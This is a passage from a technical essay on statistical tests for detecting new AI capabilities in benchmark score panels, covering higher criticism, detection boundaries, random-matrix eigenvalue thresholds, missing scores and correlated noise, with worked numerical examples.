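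Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, with a pooled p-value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence because their main comparison covers 13 compressed versions. If all 13 were harmless, the chance that at least one would get a pooled p-value that low would be about 28%. They also raise an alarm when any of their three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false alarm rate for each version to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations.

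### The weakest detectable signal

When the number of tests is very large, there is a sharp limit on what any method can detect. The mathematician Yuri Ingster derived this limit, and Donoho and Jin used it in their 2004 analysis. One of their motivating examples was the early detection of a biological attack, when a few places report slightly more cases of a symptom than usual but no single report is alarming.

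In their *rare-and-weak model*, a fraction p^(−β) of the p benchmarks shifts by

√(2r log p)

standard deviations, where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes the shifted benchmarks rarer, and a larger r makes the shift stronger. The *detection boundary* is

- r = β − 1/2, for β from 1/2 to 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β from 3/4 to 1.

As p grows, the best test's rates of false alarms and missed signals both shrink to zero if r is above the boundary. If r is below it, the two rates add up to 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing.

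The best test is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the signal, so the analyst must know β and r to use it. Higher criticism can detect signals down to the same boundary without requiring either value. The largest-score test reaches that boundary only when β is at least 3/4. For smaller β, it needs r above (1 − √(1 − β))², which is higher than the boundary for the other two tests.

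The largest-score test can miss a shift because the highest residuals are not always the most informative. With many thousands of tests, chance alone produces some residuals higher than nearly all the real signals. Donoho and Jin show that, for r below 1/4, an excess is easiest to detect at about twice the size of the shift. Signals and noise are both rare there, but signals are more common relative to the noise. As a result, higher criticism can detect that something has changed but not where. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that, in this range, most of the smallest p-values can belong to tests in which nothing has changed.

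If β is below 1/2, enough benchmarks shift for the sum and the sum of squares to work well. For 40 benchmarks, β = 1/2 corresponds to about six shifted benchmarks and β = 3/4 to between two and three. Higher criticism therefore has a theoretical advantage over the largest score only when about three to six benchmarks shift.

### Why 40 benchmarks are too few for the theorem

Suppose 2 of the 40 benchmarks shift. Then 40^(−β) = 2/40, so β is 0.81. The second formula gives a boundary of r = 0.32, which is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

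At a shift of 1.5, the largest-score test has 16% power, the sum test 12% and higher criticism about 18%. The largest-score test detects the change four times out of five only when the shift on both benchmarks reaches 3.1, twice the theoretical boundary. These figures, like those in the table, are calculated for this example. An analyst who knew which two benchmarks to watch would have 68% power at a shift of 1.5.

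No better test could close this gap completely. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, prove a limit that applies to panels of any size. If two benchmarks chosen at random from 40 shift by 1.5, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.51. At a 5% false alarm rate, the power is at most 54%, and the real maximum may be lower.

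The theorem is even more misleading for six shifted benchmarks. Its boundary is a shift of only 0.32 standard deviations, where the sum test's power is 9%, barely above its false alarm rate. Donoho and Jin warned that the number of tests needed near the boundary can be enormous. For one signal that is detectable under the theorem (β = 1/2, r = 0.05), they calculated that the higher criticism score's expected peak would be 1.64 with a million tests, below their approximate threshold of 2.29. With ten billion tests, the expected peak would be 2.29, still below the corresponding threshold of 2.50.

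That threshold, √(2 log log p), is far too low for small panels. It is 1.6 for 40 benchmarks, but limiting false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of 4.7. Evaluators should use exact calculations or simulations to set thresholds.

A common refinement of higher criticism also works badly on a small panel. Donoho and Jin often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/p, where p is the number of tests, because a single tiny one can dominate the score. With a million tests, this removes only extreme values, but with 40 it removes every p-value below 0.025, and so every residual above 1.96, which is where a rare signal is most likely to appear. Zhang and colleagues found that the refined version has little power when signals are few, and advise against this cut-off for small numbers of tests. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) also finds that leaving out the smallest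 p-values can cause a severe loss of power, while leaving out the larger ones reduces it little.

### Choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores

Testing a group of benchmarks picked because the new model did best on them can make noise look like a real shift. Suppose nothing has changed and an analyst adds up the four highest of 40 residuals, whose average values are about 2.2, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3. Dividing the total by √4, as the sum test would for four benchmarks chosen in advance, gives a z of about 3.4. If the benchmarks really had been chosen in advance, noise would produce a z that high less than one time in a thousand.

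The analyst has in effect tested all 91,390 possible groups of four from the 40 benchmarks. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the threshold for the group's z from 1.64 to 4.87. For an even chance of detection, each of the four benchmarks must then shift by 2.4 standard deviations instead of 0.82. This correction is stricter than necessary because the groups overlap, but some correction is still needed. Choosing among the four tests after seeing which one raises an alarm also requires a correction.

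Choosing the groups in advance makes much smaller shifts detectable. If the analyst divides the 40 benchmarks into ten groups of four beforehand, the correction is for ten tests and a shift of 1.3 is enough. Addario-Berry and colleagues derive the general pattern. For N separate groups of K benchmarks, the smallest detectable shift is roughly proportional to √(log N / K), so larger groups make weaker shifts detectable. If the shifted benchmarks could be any K of the n in the panel, and K is well below √n, the smallest detectable shift is roughly proportional to √(log n), so increasing K helps little.

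This saving depends on the new capability mainly raising benchmarks within the same group. Subject categories may be a poor guide, since Epoch AI found benchmarks in the same category only slightly more correlated than those in different ones. If a capability raised one benchmark in each of four groups, dividing the panel would make it harder to detect. It is reasonable to fix a few groups in advance, such as agentic tasks or visual reasoning, add one test on the whole panel, and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among all the tests. Repeating the tests for every new release requires a further correction.

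### If the noise is larger than assumed

All these thresholds depend on the size of the noise. If the noise's true standard deviation is 20% larger than the analyst believes, the sum test's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 9%, and the largest-score test's rises to 21%. The sum-of-squares test gives a false alarm more than half the time, because the extra noise on all 40 benchmarks increases the sum. Analysts can easily underestimate the noise by this much if they count only the noise from the choice of questions and ignore the ordinary variation of models around the trend.

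The shape of the noise also matters, especially for tests that rely on very small p-values. When Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to a leukaemia dataset with 3,571 genes, assuming normally distributed noise gave a p-value of about 0.00005. Estimating the noise by randomly shuffling the data gave about 0.01, which is 200 times larger but still significant.

They had already rescaled the gene scores by their own mean and standard deviation to correct for a poorly known noise level. That correction suits a search for a few unusual genes among thousands. But with the 40 residuals of one new model, subtracting the mean would erase a rise shared by all the benchmarks, which is the change pooling detects best. The noise level has to be estimated from earlier models instead.

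## When does a new capability appear as a new eigenvalue?

Tests on a single model have little power when a new skill raises a few benchmarks slightly and nobody knows which ones. Once several models have the skill, the residuals of those benchmarks become correlated. An analyst can look for this correlation in the panel's eigenvalues without knowing which benchmarks the skill affects or which models have it.

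Suppose 160 models have scores on 40 benchmarks. The analyst computes the standardised residuals as before and puts them in a table Z with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The 40-by-40 sample covariance matrix is S = ZᵀZ/160. If nothing new has appeared and the noise is independent, the true covariance matrix is the identity matrix I, so all 40 true eigenvalues equal 1. All numbers for this panel come from applying published formulas to a made-up example.

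### The eigenvalues of pure noise

The eigenvalues of S differ from 1 even when there is only noise. With 160 models, the sample correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and there are 780 pairs of benchmarks. Together, these chance correlations make some weighted combinations of benchmarks vary much more than they otherwise would, and others much less.

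The *Marchenko–Pastur law* of 1967 describes the resulting spread. If γ is the number of benchmarks divided by the number of models, and γ is at most 1, the eigenvalues fill the range from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx).

For 40 benchmarks and 160 models, γ is 0.25 and the range is 0.25 to 2.25. Noise alone therefore makes some combination of benchmarks appear to have more than twice its true variance. The law holds in the limit where the numbers of benchmarks and models both grow while their ratio stays fixed. The noise must be independent and have equal variance, but it does not have to be normally distributed.

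### What a new skill adds

Now let a fraction f of the models have a new skill that raises their scores on k benchmarks by δ noise standard deviations. Whether a model has the skill is a yes-or-no variable with variance f(1 − f). The skill therefore adds f(1 − f)δ² to the variance of each of the k benchmarks and to the covariance of every pair of them. The true covariance becomes

I + θvvᵀ, with θ = f(1 − f)kδ².

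Here v is a list of 40 weights, equal to 1/√k for the k benchmarks that respond and 0 for the rest. The model is called the *spiked covariance model*, which Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001. The spike has strength θ, so the true variance along v is 1 + θ instead of 1.

The factor f(1 − f) is largest when half the models have the skill. It shrinks as the skill becomes more common, and the spike disappears once every model has it. By then the benchmarks' average scores have risen, but the models no longer differ in this skill, so an eigenvalue test can detect it only while it is spreading.

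### The BBP transition

A spike with a true variance of 1 + θ = 1.7 may not show up as a separate eigenvalue in this panel, because 1.7 is well inside the range that noise produces. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in 2005 that such a spike separates from the noise only above a sharp threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicists Edwards and Jones had already found the same phenomenon in disordered magnets.

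Li (2025), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models*, states the result for the covariance model. If θ is at most √γ, the largest eigenvalue of a large panel settles at the noise edge, (1 + √γ)², exactly as it would without a spike, and its eigenvector carries no information about v. If θ is above √γ, the largest eigenvalue separates from the others and settles at

(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

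Its eigenvector then points partly towards v. The squared overlap between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, tends to (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ).

The table applies these formulas to a skill that raises 8 of the 40 benchmarks by one standard deviation. The threshold is √0.25 = 0.5.

| Share of models with the skill | Spike strength θ | Predicted largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the true direction |
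|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 2.32 | 0.38 |
| 15% | 1.02 | 2.52 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 2.92 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.38 | 0.83 |

The spike passes the threshold when about 6.7% of the models have the skill, or 11 of the 160. When only 8 models have it, the largest eigenvalue looks like noise.

Above the threshold, noise inflates the eigenvalue. If the observed eigenvalue in this panel is 2.8, solving the formula for θ gives 1.37, whereas treating 2.8 as the true variance would give 1.8. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes *shrinkage* methods, which correct eigenvalues for this inflation.

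The threshold is high because the analyst has to search every combination of benchmarks. If the analyst knew which eight benchmarks to watch, a test of the variance of their sum would detect the skill about 90% of the time when only 5% of models had it.

### Why adding old models can hurt

Adding models lowers the threshold, but this helps detect a skill only if the skill is as common among the added models as among the rest. With 320 models instead of 160, the threshold falls to 0.35, and a skill held by 5% of models passes it. Adding old models that all lack the skill lowers f, the share of models with the skill, faster than it lowers the threshold.

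Suppose only recent models have the skill. In a panel of the 40 latest models, the spike passes the threshold when 6 of them have the skill. With 160 models it takes 11, and with 640 it takes 21. For early detection, an analyst should therefore use older models to estimate the trend and the noise level, but compute the eigenvalues from recent ones. In a very small panel, however, the theory is less accurate and each eigenvalue varies more by chance.

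Adding benchmarks makes a new skill easier to detect only if enough of them respond to it. Adding 40 benchmarks that do not respond would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71 and leave θ unchanged.

### Passing the threshold does not ensure detection

The largest eigenvalue also varies from one panel to the next. Under the null hypothesis, it follows the *Tracy–Widom distribution* once it has been centred and scaled. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, give the scaling: for c = γ and n models, the quantity

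n^(2/3) c^(1/6) (1 + √c)^(−4/3) × (largest eigenvalue − (1 + √c)²)

has a known distribution, which exceeds 0.98 only 5% of the time. In this panel, the largest noise eigenvalue averages about 2.16, and the 5% critical value is about 2.32.

That is also the predicted eigenvalue when 10% of models have the skill. A spike 44% stronger than the threshold therefore sets off the alarm only about half the time. Under a normal approximation, the power is roughly 80% when θ reaches 1, which happens when 15% of the models, or about 23, have the skill.

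An alarm near the threshold also gives only a rough idea of which benchmarks have changed. At 10% of models, the eigenvector's average weight on the eight responding benchmarks is about 0.22, and the weights on the other 32 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The eight benchmarks with the largest weights would include about five of the responding ones, compared with an average of 1.6 if eight were chosen at random.

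Two common habits make the spike weaker still:

- Analysts often rescale every column of a panel to a variance of 1. If they use the same 160 models to do so, they remove part of the signal, because the skill has raised the variance of the columns it affects.
- They may also estimate each model's general ability from the same 40 scores. If all the benchmarks have equal loadings, the estimate absorbs a fifth of the spike, because 8 of the 40 benchmarks respond.

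Either habit alone cuts θ from 0.72 to about 0.58, which gives a predicted eigenvalue of 2.26, below the critical value. The analyst can avoid the first loss by taking the noise level from earlier models. The second is harder to avoid because the analyst would have to predict a model's general ability from something other than its scores, such as its release date, which is less accurate.

### Missing scores

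Most scores are missing from real panels, which severely weakens the eigenvalue test. Suppose each score is present independently with probability q, and the analyst enters a residual of 0 for each missing one. This multiplies the variance of each column by q and the covariance of two columns by q², because a model contributes to the covariance only if it has both scores. After the analyst rescales the columns to a variance of 1, the noise range is unchanged, but the spike has shrunk from θ to about qθ.

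In a panel that is one-fifth full, a spike must therefore be about five times as strong as in a full panel to appear as a new eigenvalue. Counting pairs of scores gives the same factor. With 160 models and a fifth of the scores present, two benchmarks share about six models, so the error in their correlation is five times as large as in a full panel.

In the example, even a skill held by half the models would then go undetected, because its effective strength would be 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. A skill held by 10% of the models would have to raise scores on each of the eight benchmarks by almost 1.9 standard deviations to reach the threshold, compared with 0.83 in a full panel.

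The panel of Ho and colleagues, which has 179 models, 38 benchmarks and only 19% of the scores filled in, would require a θ of about 2.4. To pass that threshold, a skill held by half of the models and worth one standard deviation would have to affect at least 10 of the 38 benchmarks. In the complete panel from *One Capability or Many?*, which has 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the same skill would pass the threshold if it affected two. A small, complete panel can therefore be much more sensitive than a large, mostly empty one, provided its benchmarks respond to the skill.

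These figures assume that scores are missing at random. In practice, the recent part of a panel may have fewer missing scores than average, and an analyst can choose the most complete block of it.

The qθ rule follows from the covariance calculation above. The closest published theorem is in Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*. They prove that a BBP transition still occurs when random deletion sets most entries of both the noise and the spike to zero, as long as the average row keeps many more than log n non-zero noise entries, where n is the size of the matrix. Their theorem covers symmetric matrices in which noise and spike entries are deleted separately, whereas a missing score removes both at once. The theorem makes it more credible that a transition persists when scores are missing, but it does not prove the qθ rule for benchmark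 panels.

### Weak signals below the threshold

Onatski and colleagues show that a new skill can sometimes be detected from eigenvalues even below the BBP threshold, which some earlier work called a fundamental limit. Below the threshold, in a large panel, a test based on the largest eigenvalue detects the skill no more often than it gives false alarms. But the spike shifts all the other eigenvalues very slightly away from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and a test on the whole spectrum can use these shifts.

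Their formulas give the best power that any eigenvalue test can reach. At a 5% false alarm rate and with a known noise level, it is

1 − Φ(1.645 − √(−½ log(1 − θ²/γ))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If 5% of the models in the example have the skill, this comes to 16%. If the analyst does not know the overall noise level, the limit falls to 10%. A simpler test by Ledoit and Wolf, based on the squared differences between S and the identity matrix, reaches 9%.

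The limit rises to 100% as θ approaches the threshold, but very slowly. It is 29% when θ is 95% of the threshold and 40% when θ is 99%. In practice, whole-spectrum tests make the threshold less sharp but don't lower it much.

*Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (Jung, Chung and Lee, 2023) expresses the same limit as a sum of error rates. In the 5% case, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 0.74, compared with 1 for guessing. The paper also constructs a test that reaches this limit for normally distributed noise without knowing the spike's direction. For other kinds of noise, transforming each residual before computing the eigenvalues can lower the threshold, but the best transformation depends on the exact distribution of the noise, which evaluators rarely know.

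#### Searching for a few benchmarks

If a new skill affects only a few benchmarks, an analyst can use that sparsity to help detect it. Li reports that an exhaustive search over small groups of variables can detect sufficiently sparse spikes below the BBP threshold. However, the search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and there is strong evidence that a large class of faster algorithms cannot do the same.

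This computational barrier hardly matters for benchmark panels. Forty benchmarks form about 77 million groups of eight, and a computer can check them all. But testing so many groups raises the threshold for detection. With a Bonferroni correction for 77 million tests, the search has an even chance of detecting a skill that affects eight benchmarks at a θ of about 0.85, while the largest-eigenvalue test needs only 0.72. For a skill that affects two benchmarks, there are just 780 pairs to check, and the search needs a θ of about 0.49. The search is the better test only when the skill affects about five benchmarks or fewer. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows how many benchmarks respond and that they all respond equally.

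A second panel can also lower the threshold. Li studies two data sets whose spikes point in similar but not identical directions. Suppose two evaluators each test a different set of 160 models on the same 40 benchmarks, and the skill affects the benchmarks in nearly the same way in both panels (the two directions have a correlation of 0.9). The threshold for each panel falls from 0.5 to about 0.37, which a skill held by 5% of the models in each panel would just exceed. If the directions were identical, the threshold would fall to 0.35, the same as for one panel of 320 models. Like the BBP theorem, these limits describe very large panels.

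#### Several new skills at once

Developers may add several skills in the same period, each too weak to separate from the noise. *Detecting Rare and Weak Spikes in Large Covariance Matrices* (Ke, 2016) studies this case when the number of spikes grows with the size of the data. In part of the range where the Tracy–Widom test has no power, two other tests reach full power. One adds up all the eigenvalues, and the other checks whether the sum of the largest few is unusually large, without fixing in advance how many to include.

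In the example panel, the sum of all 40 eigenvalues averages 40 under the null hypothesis and exceeds 41.2 about 5% of the time. Four unrelated skills, each with a θ of 0.38, would raise that average to 41.5. The sum test would then detect a change about 70% of the time, even though each skill is below the BBP threshold.

The sum test's power depends on knowing the noise level almost exactly. If the true noise variance were 3% higher than the analyst assumed, the sum would rise by 1.2 without any new skill, and the false alarm rate would go from 5% to about 50%. Evaluators can rarely estimate noise that precisely, so the test is of little use for benchmark panels.

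Several skills that appear at once are also hard to tell apart. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, consider many equally strong spikes whose number is a fixed share of the matrix size. As this share grows from zero, the strength at which the spikes' eigenvalues form a group separate from the noise rises with the cube root of the share. For four skills in a panel of 40 benchmarks, their leading-order formula gives a threshold of about 0.96 instead of 0.5, though this is only a rough guide with so few spikes. This threshold is for separating the skills from the noise and counting them, and an analyst might notice a change well before then.

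### Setting the alarm level on real data

*Mathematics of Data Science* warns that counting the eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge is often too simple in practice, partly because noise can be stronger in some parts of the data than in others. It suggests instead shuffling each column of the table separately, which destroys any link between columns but keeps each column's values. The analyst computes the largest eigenvalue of many shuffled tables and raises an alarm only if the original table's largest eigenvalue exceeds nearly all of them.

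*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses a version of this method that is well suited to incomplete panels, though its data are language models' yes-or-no judgements rather than benchmark scores. It shuffles each model's judgements 100 times, leaving missing entries in place, and counts an eigenvalue as signal if it is above the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

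Shuffling does not protect against noise that differs from model to model. Noise levels can differ a lot because some models have results from many runs and others from only one. Suppose half the models have a noise variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, which keeps the average at 1. The edge of the noise range then moves from 2.25 to about 2.48, according to a formula in Bocchi and colleagues. Shuffling each benchmark's column mixes precise and noisy models, so it still gives an edge near 2.25, and noise alone would set off the alarm more often than not. Dividing each model's residuals by its noise level solves the problem if the levels are known. If they are not, the analyst can randomly flip the sign of each residual instead of shuffling. This keeps every model's noise level in place but assumes that the noise is symmetric.

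Bocchi and colleagues show that for some distributions of unequal noise levels, the overlap between the eigenvector and the spike jumps to a substantial value at the threshold instead of growing from zero. In these cases, informative eigenvectors can appear well below the theoretical threshold in finite panels, but the results vary strongly from one data set to another.

Comparing eigenvalues with those from shuffled data can also miss real structure. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) simulated a questionnaire with four groups of respondents and found that every eigenvalue was compatible with the shuffled data. In another simulation, which had five factors, up to six eigenvalues stood out. The number of outlying eigenvalues is therefore an unreliable count of new skills.

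### Published uses on benchmark scores

Researchers have applied parts of this theory to benchmark panels, but no published study seems to have used it to test residual scores for a new capability.

The most direct application is *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026), which states both the Marchenko–Pastur edge and the BBP threshold for leaderboard scores and uses the edge to remove noise from estimates of effective dimensionality. Its data include scores for 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI. In a panel of that shape, the noise edge would be 3.2 and the threshold 0.80, so only a strong new factor could separate from the noise. Wang analyses raw scores at one point in time, and the null hypothesis is that the benchmarks are independent. The general factor alone is enough to reject that hypothesis, so rejecting it doesn't show whether a new capability has appeared.

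Sha and Zhao also take their baseline for random data from the Marchenko–Pastur law. It agreed with shuffled data to within 10% for all 22 of their benchmarks and suites. This suggests that the law describes noise well even in pass/fail tables, although they checked their measure of dimensionality and not the largest eigenvalue.

The closest analogue to a test on residuals comes from Kearns, who applied parallel analysis to a table of benchmark scores before and after subtracting the effect of model size. In the residuals, a sixth factor was marginally above the noise level, but Kearns kept five, partly because some of the later statistical models did not control for size. Kearns analyzed a fixed set of AI models and did not compare earlier models with later ones.

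Outside benchmarking, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur edge and Tracy–Widom fluctuations to neural network weights, where an eigenvalue clearly beyond the edge also counts as structure.

Testing residuals instead of raw scores can reverse the conclusion. *One Capability or Many?* kept only one factor because the second eigenvalue, 0.91, was below the limit of 1.57 from random tables. But the random tables had a variance of 1 in every direction. In the benchmark scores, the general factor accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which left an average of 0.22 for each of the other eleven directions. If those eleven directions contained only noise of equal variance, the Marchenko–Pastur edge for 96 models would be about 0.40, far below 0.91.

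This calculation does not prove there is a second factor, because it assumes that all twelve benchmarks have equally large residuals. A single benchmark that follows the general factor less closely than the others would also produce a large eigenvalue. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would have to divide each benchmark's residuals by that benchmark's noise level and check whether the eigenvalue still stood out.

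## What changes when benchmarks or models are not independent?

The tests so far assumed that the noise in a model's scores is independent across benchmarks, and the eigenvalue tests also assumed that the models are independent of one another. Real panels violate both assumptions. The numbers for panels of 40 benchmarks again come from applying standard formulas to made-up examples.

### Two kinds of correlation

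The high correlations between benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's median of 0.73, come largely from general ability. Subtracting the scores that general ability predicts removes most of these correlations.

The noise in a single model's scores can also be correlated across benchmarks. If the test software parses a new model's answers incorrectly because of their format, the model loses points on every benchmark that uses this software, however capable it is. According to Kearns, the Open LLM Leaderboard ran all 4,576 models through one public version of its test software. This makes the results reproducible, but a fault in the software could distort all six of a model's scores at once. Shared prompts, shared question sources and contamination (test questions in a model's training data) can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' finding that question format matters also suggests that benchmarks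 have more in common than the abilities they measure.

The false alarm rate depends on the correlation that remains in the residuals of ordinary models. Some of this correlation may come from differences in general ability. For example, if the analyst predicts scores from release dates alone, the residuals still contain the ability differences between models of the same age.

### What correlated noise does to pooling

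If p residuals each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ²(1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p.

If p benchmarks each have noise variance σ² and every pair has a positive noise correlation ρ, their average has noise variance σ²(1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p, compared with σ²/p if the noise were independent. Averaging them therefore reduces noise only as much as averaging p/(1 + (p − 1)ρ) independent benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.1, 40 benchmarks are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and 400 are equivalent to fewer than 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

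An analyst who ignores the correlation sets the sum test's threshold too low. The table shows the resulting false alarm rate when the intended rate is 5%. The last column gives the test's power with the corrected threshold when all 40 benchmarks shift by 0.47 standard deviations.

| Noise correlation | Effective number of benchmarks | False alarm rate without correction | Power after correction |
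|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 22 | 11% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 17% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 23% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 32% | 21% |

Correlation affects the other tests less. At a correlation of 0.1, the sum-of-squares test's false alarm rate rises only to about 7%. The largest-score test's rate stays at or below 5%, because the Bonferroni correction is valid under any kind of dependence.

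Only the average correlation over all pairs of benchmarks matters for the sum test. If the 40 benchmarks came from four suites of ten, with a noise correlation of 0.43 within each suite and none between suites, the average would again be about 0.1 and the test would be weakened just as much.

A correlation of 0.1 between two benchmarks is hard to detect with 160 models, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.08. But the analyst can calibrate the sum test without estimating the correlation for each pair, by computing Z for each earlier model and measuring the standard deviation of the results. At a correlation of 0.1, this standard deviation would be 2.2 instead of 1, which raises the 5% threshold from 1.64 to 3.64. With 160 unrelated models, the estimate of the standard deviation has an error of about 6%.

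*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) gives a genetics example in which correcting for correlation changes the conclusion. A group of 15 genes with a related function had an average z-value of 0.842. Only one in 500 random groups of 15 genes had a higher average, a p-value of 0.002. Shuffling the samples between the two conditions, which preserves the correlations between genes, gave a p-value of 0.048. An average correlation of roughly 0.14 would be enough to explain the difference between the two p-values. An evaluator who compares a new model's average on four agentic benchmarks with its average on random sets of four makes the same mistake, because the random sets don't preserve the correlation between the agentic benchmarks.

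### When known correlation helps

Suppose the residuals of ordinary models on benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and a new capability raises A by 0.5 standard deviations without changing B. The residual on B partly predicts the noise in A, so subtracting 0.7 times B's residual from A's reduces the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The shift of 0.5 is now 0.70 standard deviations of the remaining noise.

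*Whitening* extends this to the whole panel. The analyst takes the benchmarks one at a time, subtracts what the previous ones predict, and divides by the standard deviation of what remains. The results are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary residuals and δ lists the shifts, the strength of the signal is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Its square root is the number of standard deviations by which the best weighted sum of the residuals moves. When every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ, the strength equals

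(A − ρB/(1 + (p − 1)ρ))/(1 − ρ),

where A is the sum of the squared shifts and B is the square of their sum. The table applies this to 40 benchmarks and a shift of 0.5. The power is for a 5% false alarm rate and an analyst who knows which benchmarks to watch.

| Benchmarks that shift | Strength, independent | Power, independent | Strength, correlation 0.7 | Power, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
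| 4 | 1.0 | 26% | 3.0 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 47% | 6.3 | 80% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 72% | 8.4 | 90% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 94% | 0.35 | 15% |

If the analyst predicts scores from release dates alone, the prediction errors on different benchmarks could have a correlation of 0.7. Ordinary models would then often score above or below prediction on all 40 benchmarks together, so a new capability that raises every score would look like ordinary variation in general ability. A capability that raises only four scores would stand out, because ordinary models rarely do better than predicted on four benchmarks and as predicted on the other 36.

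### Higher criticism for correlated noise

The analyst in the table knows where to look for a shift, whereas *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) treats the case where the shifts could be anywhere. Whitening spreads each shift over a small cluster of neighbouring values, so innovated higher criticism first recombines each cluster into a single stronger value and then applies higher criticism. In the paper's illustration, 100 variables have a correlation of 0.4 with their immediate neighbours, and three of them shift by 1. Whitening raises these shifts to about 1.2, and by the paper's formula, recombining would raise them to about 1.3.

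The simulations used 500 variables with the same correlation and shifted about 22 of them by 1.8 standard deviations. The lowest achievable sum of the false alarm and miss rates was 0.20 for ordinary higher criticism, 0.07 after whitening and 0.03 for the innovated version.

Hall and Jin conclude that signals are hardest to detect in independent noise. In the theory of rare and weak signals, correlation divides the boundary value of r by the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, which are never below 1. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, these entries are about 1.67, so a shift can be 23% smaller and still be detectable. This is consistent with the last row of the table because their theorem assumes few, randomly placed shifts, which cannot resemble a general factor.

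The theorem also assumes that correlations fade with the distance between variables, as they do in a time series. Benchmarks have no such order, and a general factor makes all their scores correlated. Whitening does not need this assumption, but the guarantee for innovated higher criticism applies to benchmark panels only if the analyst first removes the common factors.

### Estimating the correlations

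Donoho and Jin say correlation can help detection when it is known or accurately estimated. For 40 benchmarks, the covariance matrix Σ contains 780 correlations and 40 variances. Hall and Jin estimate the noise structure from a separate, longer record, whose length must grow faster than the number of variables. For shifts on two of 40 benchmarks, their formula implies that the record should be much longer than about 80 observations. This is only a rough guide because they derived the condition for time series.

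If the residuals are normally distributed and the analyst estimates Σ from N earlier models with complete scores on p benchmarks, whitening retains on average exactly (N − p + 2)/(N + 1) of the signal strength. With 40 benchmarks, this is 76% for 160 models, 36% for 60 and 5% for 40. With fewer than 40 models, the estimate of Σ has no inverse.

The error also causes false alarms. With Σ estimated from 160 models, the sum of the squared whitened residuals exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 55.8 about 40% of the time. The correct threshold is about 79.

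Whitening is especially risky when two benchmarks are nearly identical. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96 across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, but Sha and Zhao found only 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. Suppose a large new model scores one standard deviation higher on one of these benchmarks than on the other. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, this gap is 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores when the correlation is 0.96, but only 2.1 times when it is 0.88. Whitening with the whole leaderboard's correlation would therefore make a mildly unusual large model look like a discovery.

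A simpler model of Σ needs less data. With one general factor and separate noise for each benchmark, the analyst estimates 40 loadings and 40 noise variances instead of 820 numbers. Each further factor the analyst has to subtract, such as the agentic strength of Claude models, adds about 40 more numbers to estimate.

### The empirical null

Efron instead estimates the combined effect of correlation and other errors from the test results themselves. The analyst makes a histogram of many z-values and assumes that most of those near zero come from tests in which nothing has changed. The analyst then fits a normal curve to the centre of the histogram, estimating both its mean and standard deviation, and uses this curve rather than the standard normal distribution to compute p-values. Efron calls the fitted curve the *empirical null*.

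The choice between the theoretical and the empirical null can greatly change the number of discoveries. In a comparison of 3,226 genes between two groups of breast cancer patients, a standard procedure yielded 107 discoveries with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV study, where the central peak was narrower than theory predicts, switching to the empirical null raised the number from 22 to 180.

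Correlation alone can widen or narrow the histogram in this way, even if each z-value individually follows the standard normal distribution. Efron simulated 1,000 data sets with the same degree of correlation as the breast cancer data and applied a procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. The proportion of false discoveries averaged 9% overall, but it averaged 3% in the 50 data sets with the narrowest histograms and 29% in the 50 with the widest.

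To adapt the method to a benchmark panel, the analyst has to estimate the noise from earlier models, by computing the pooled statistic for each of them and fitting the curve to the centre of the results. A few earlier models may have had new capabilities of their own, but they would distort the curve little because the fit uses only the centre. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 independent z-values, the estimated standard deviation had an error of about 3%. With 160 models the error would be about 9%, so a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate could easily have one of 4% or 7%.

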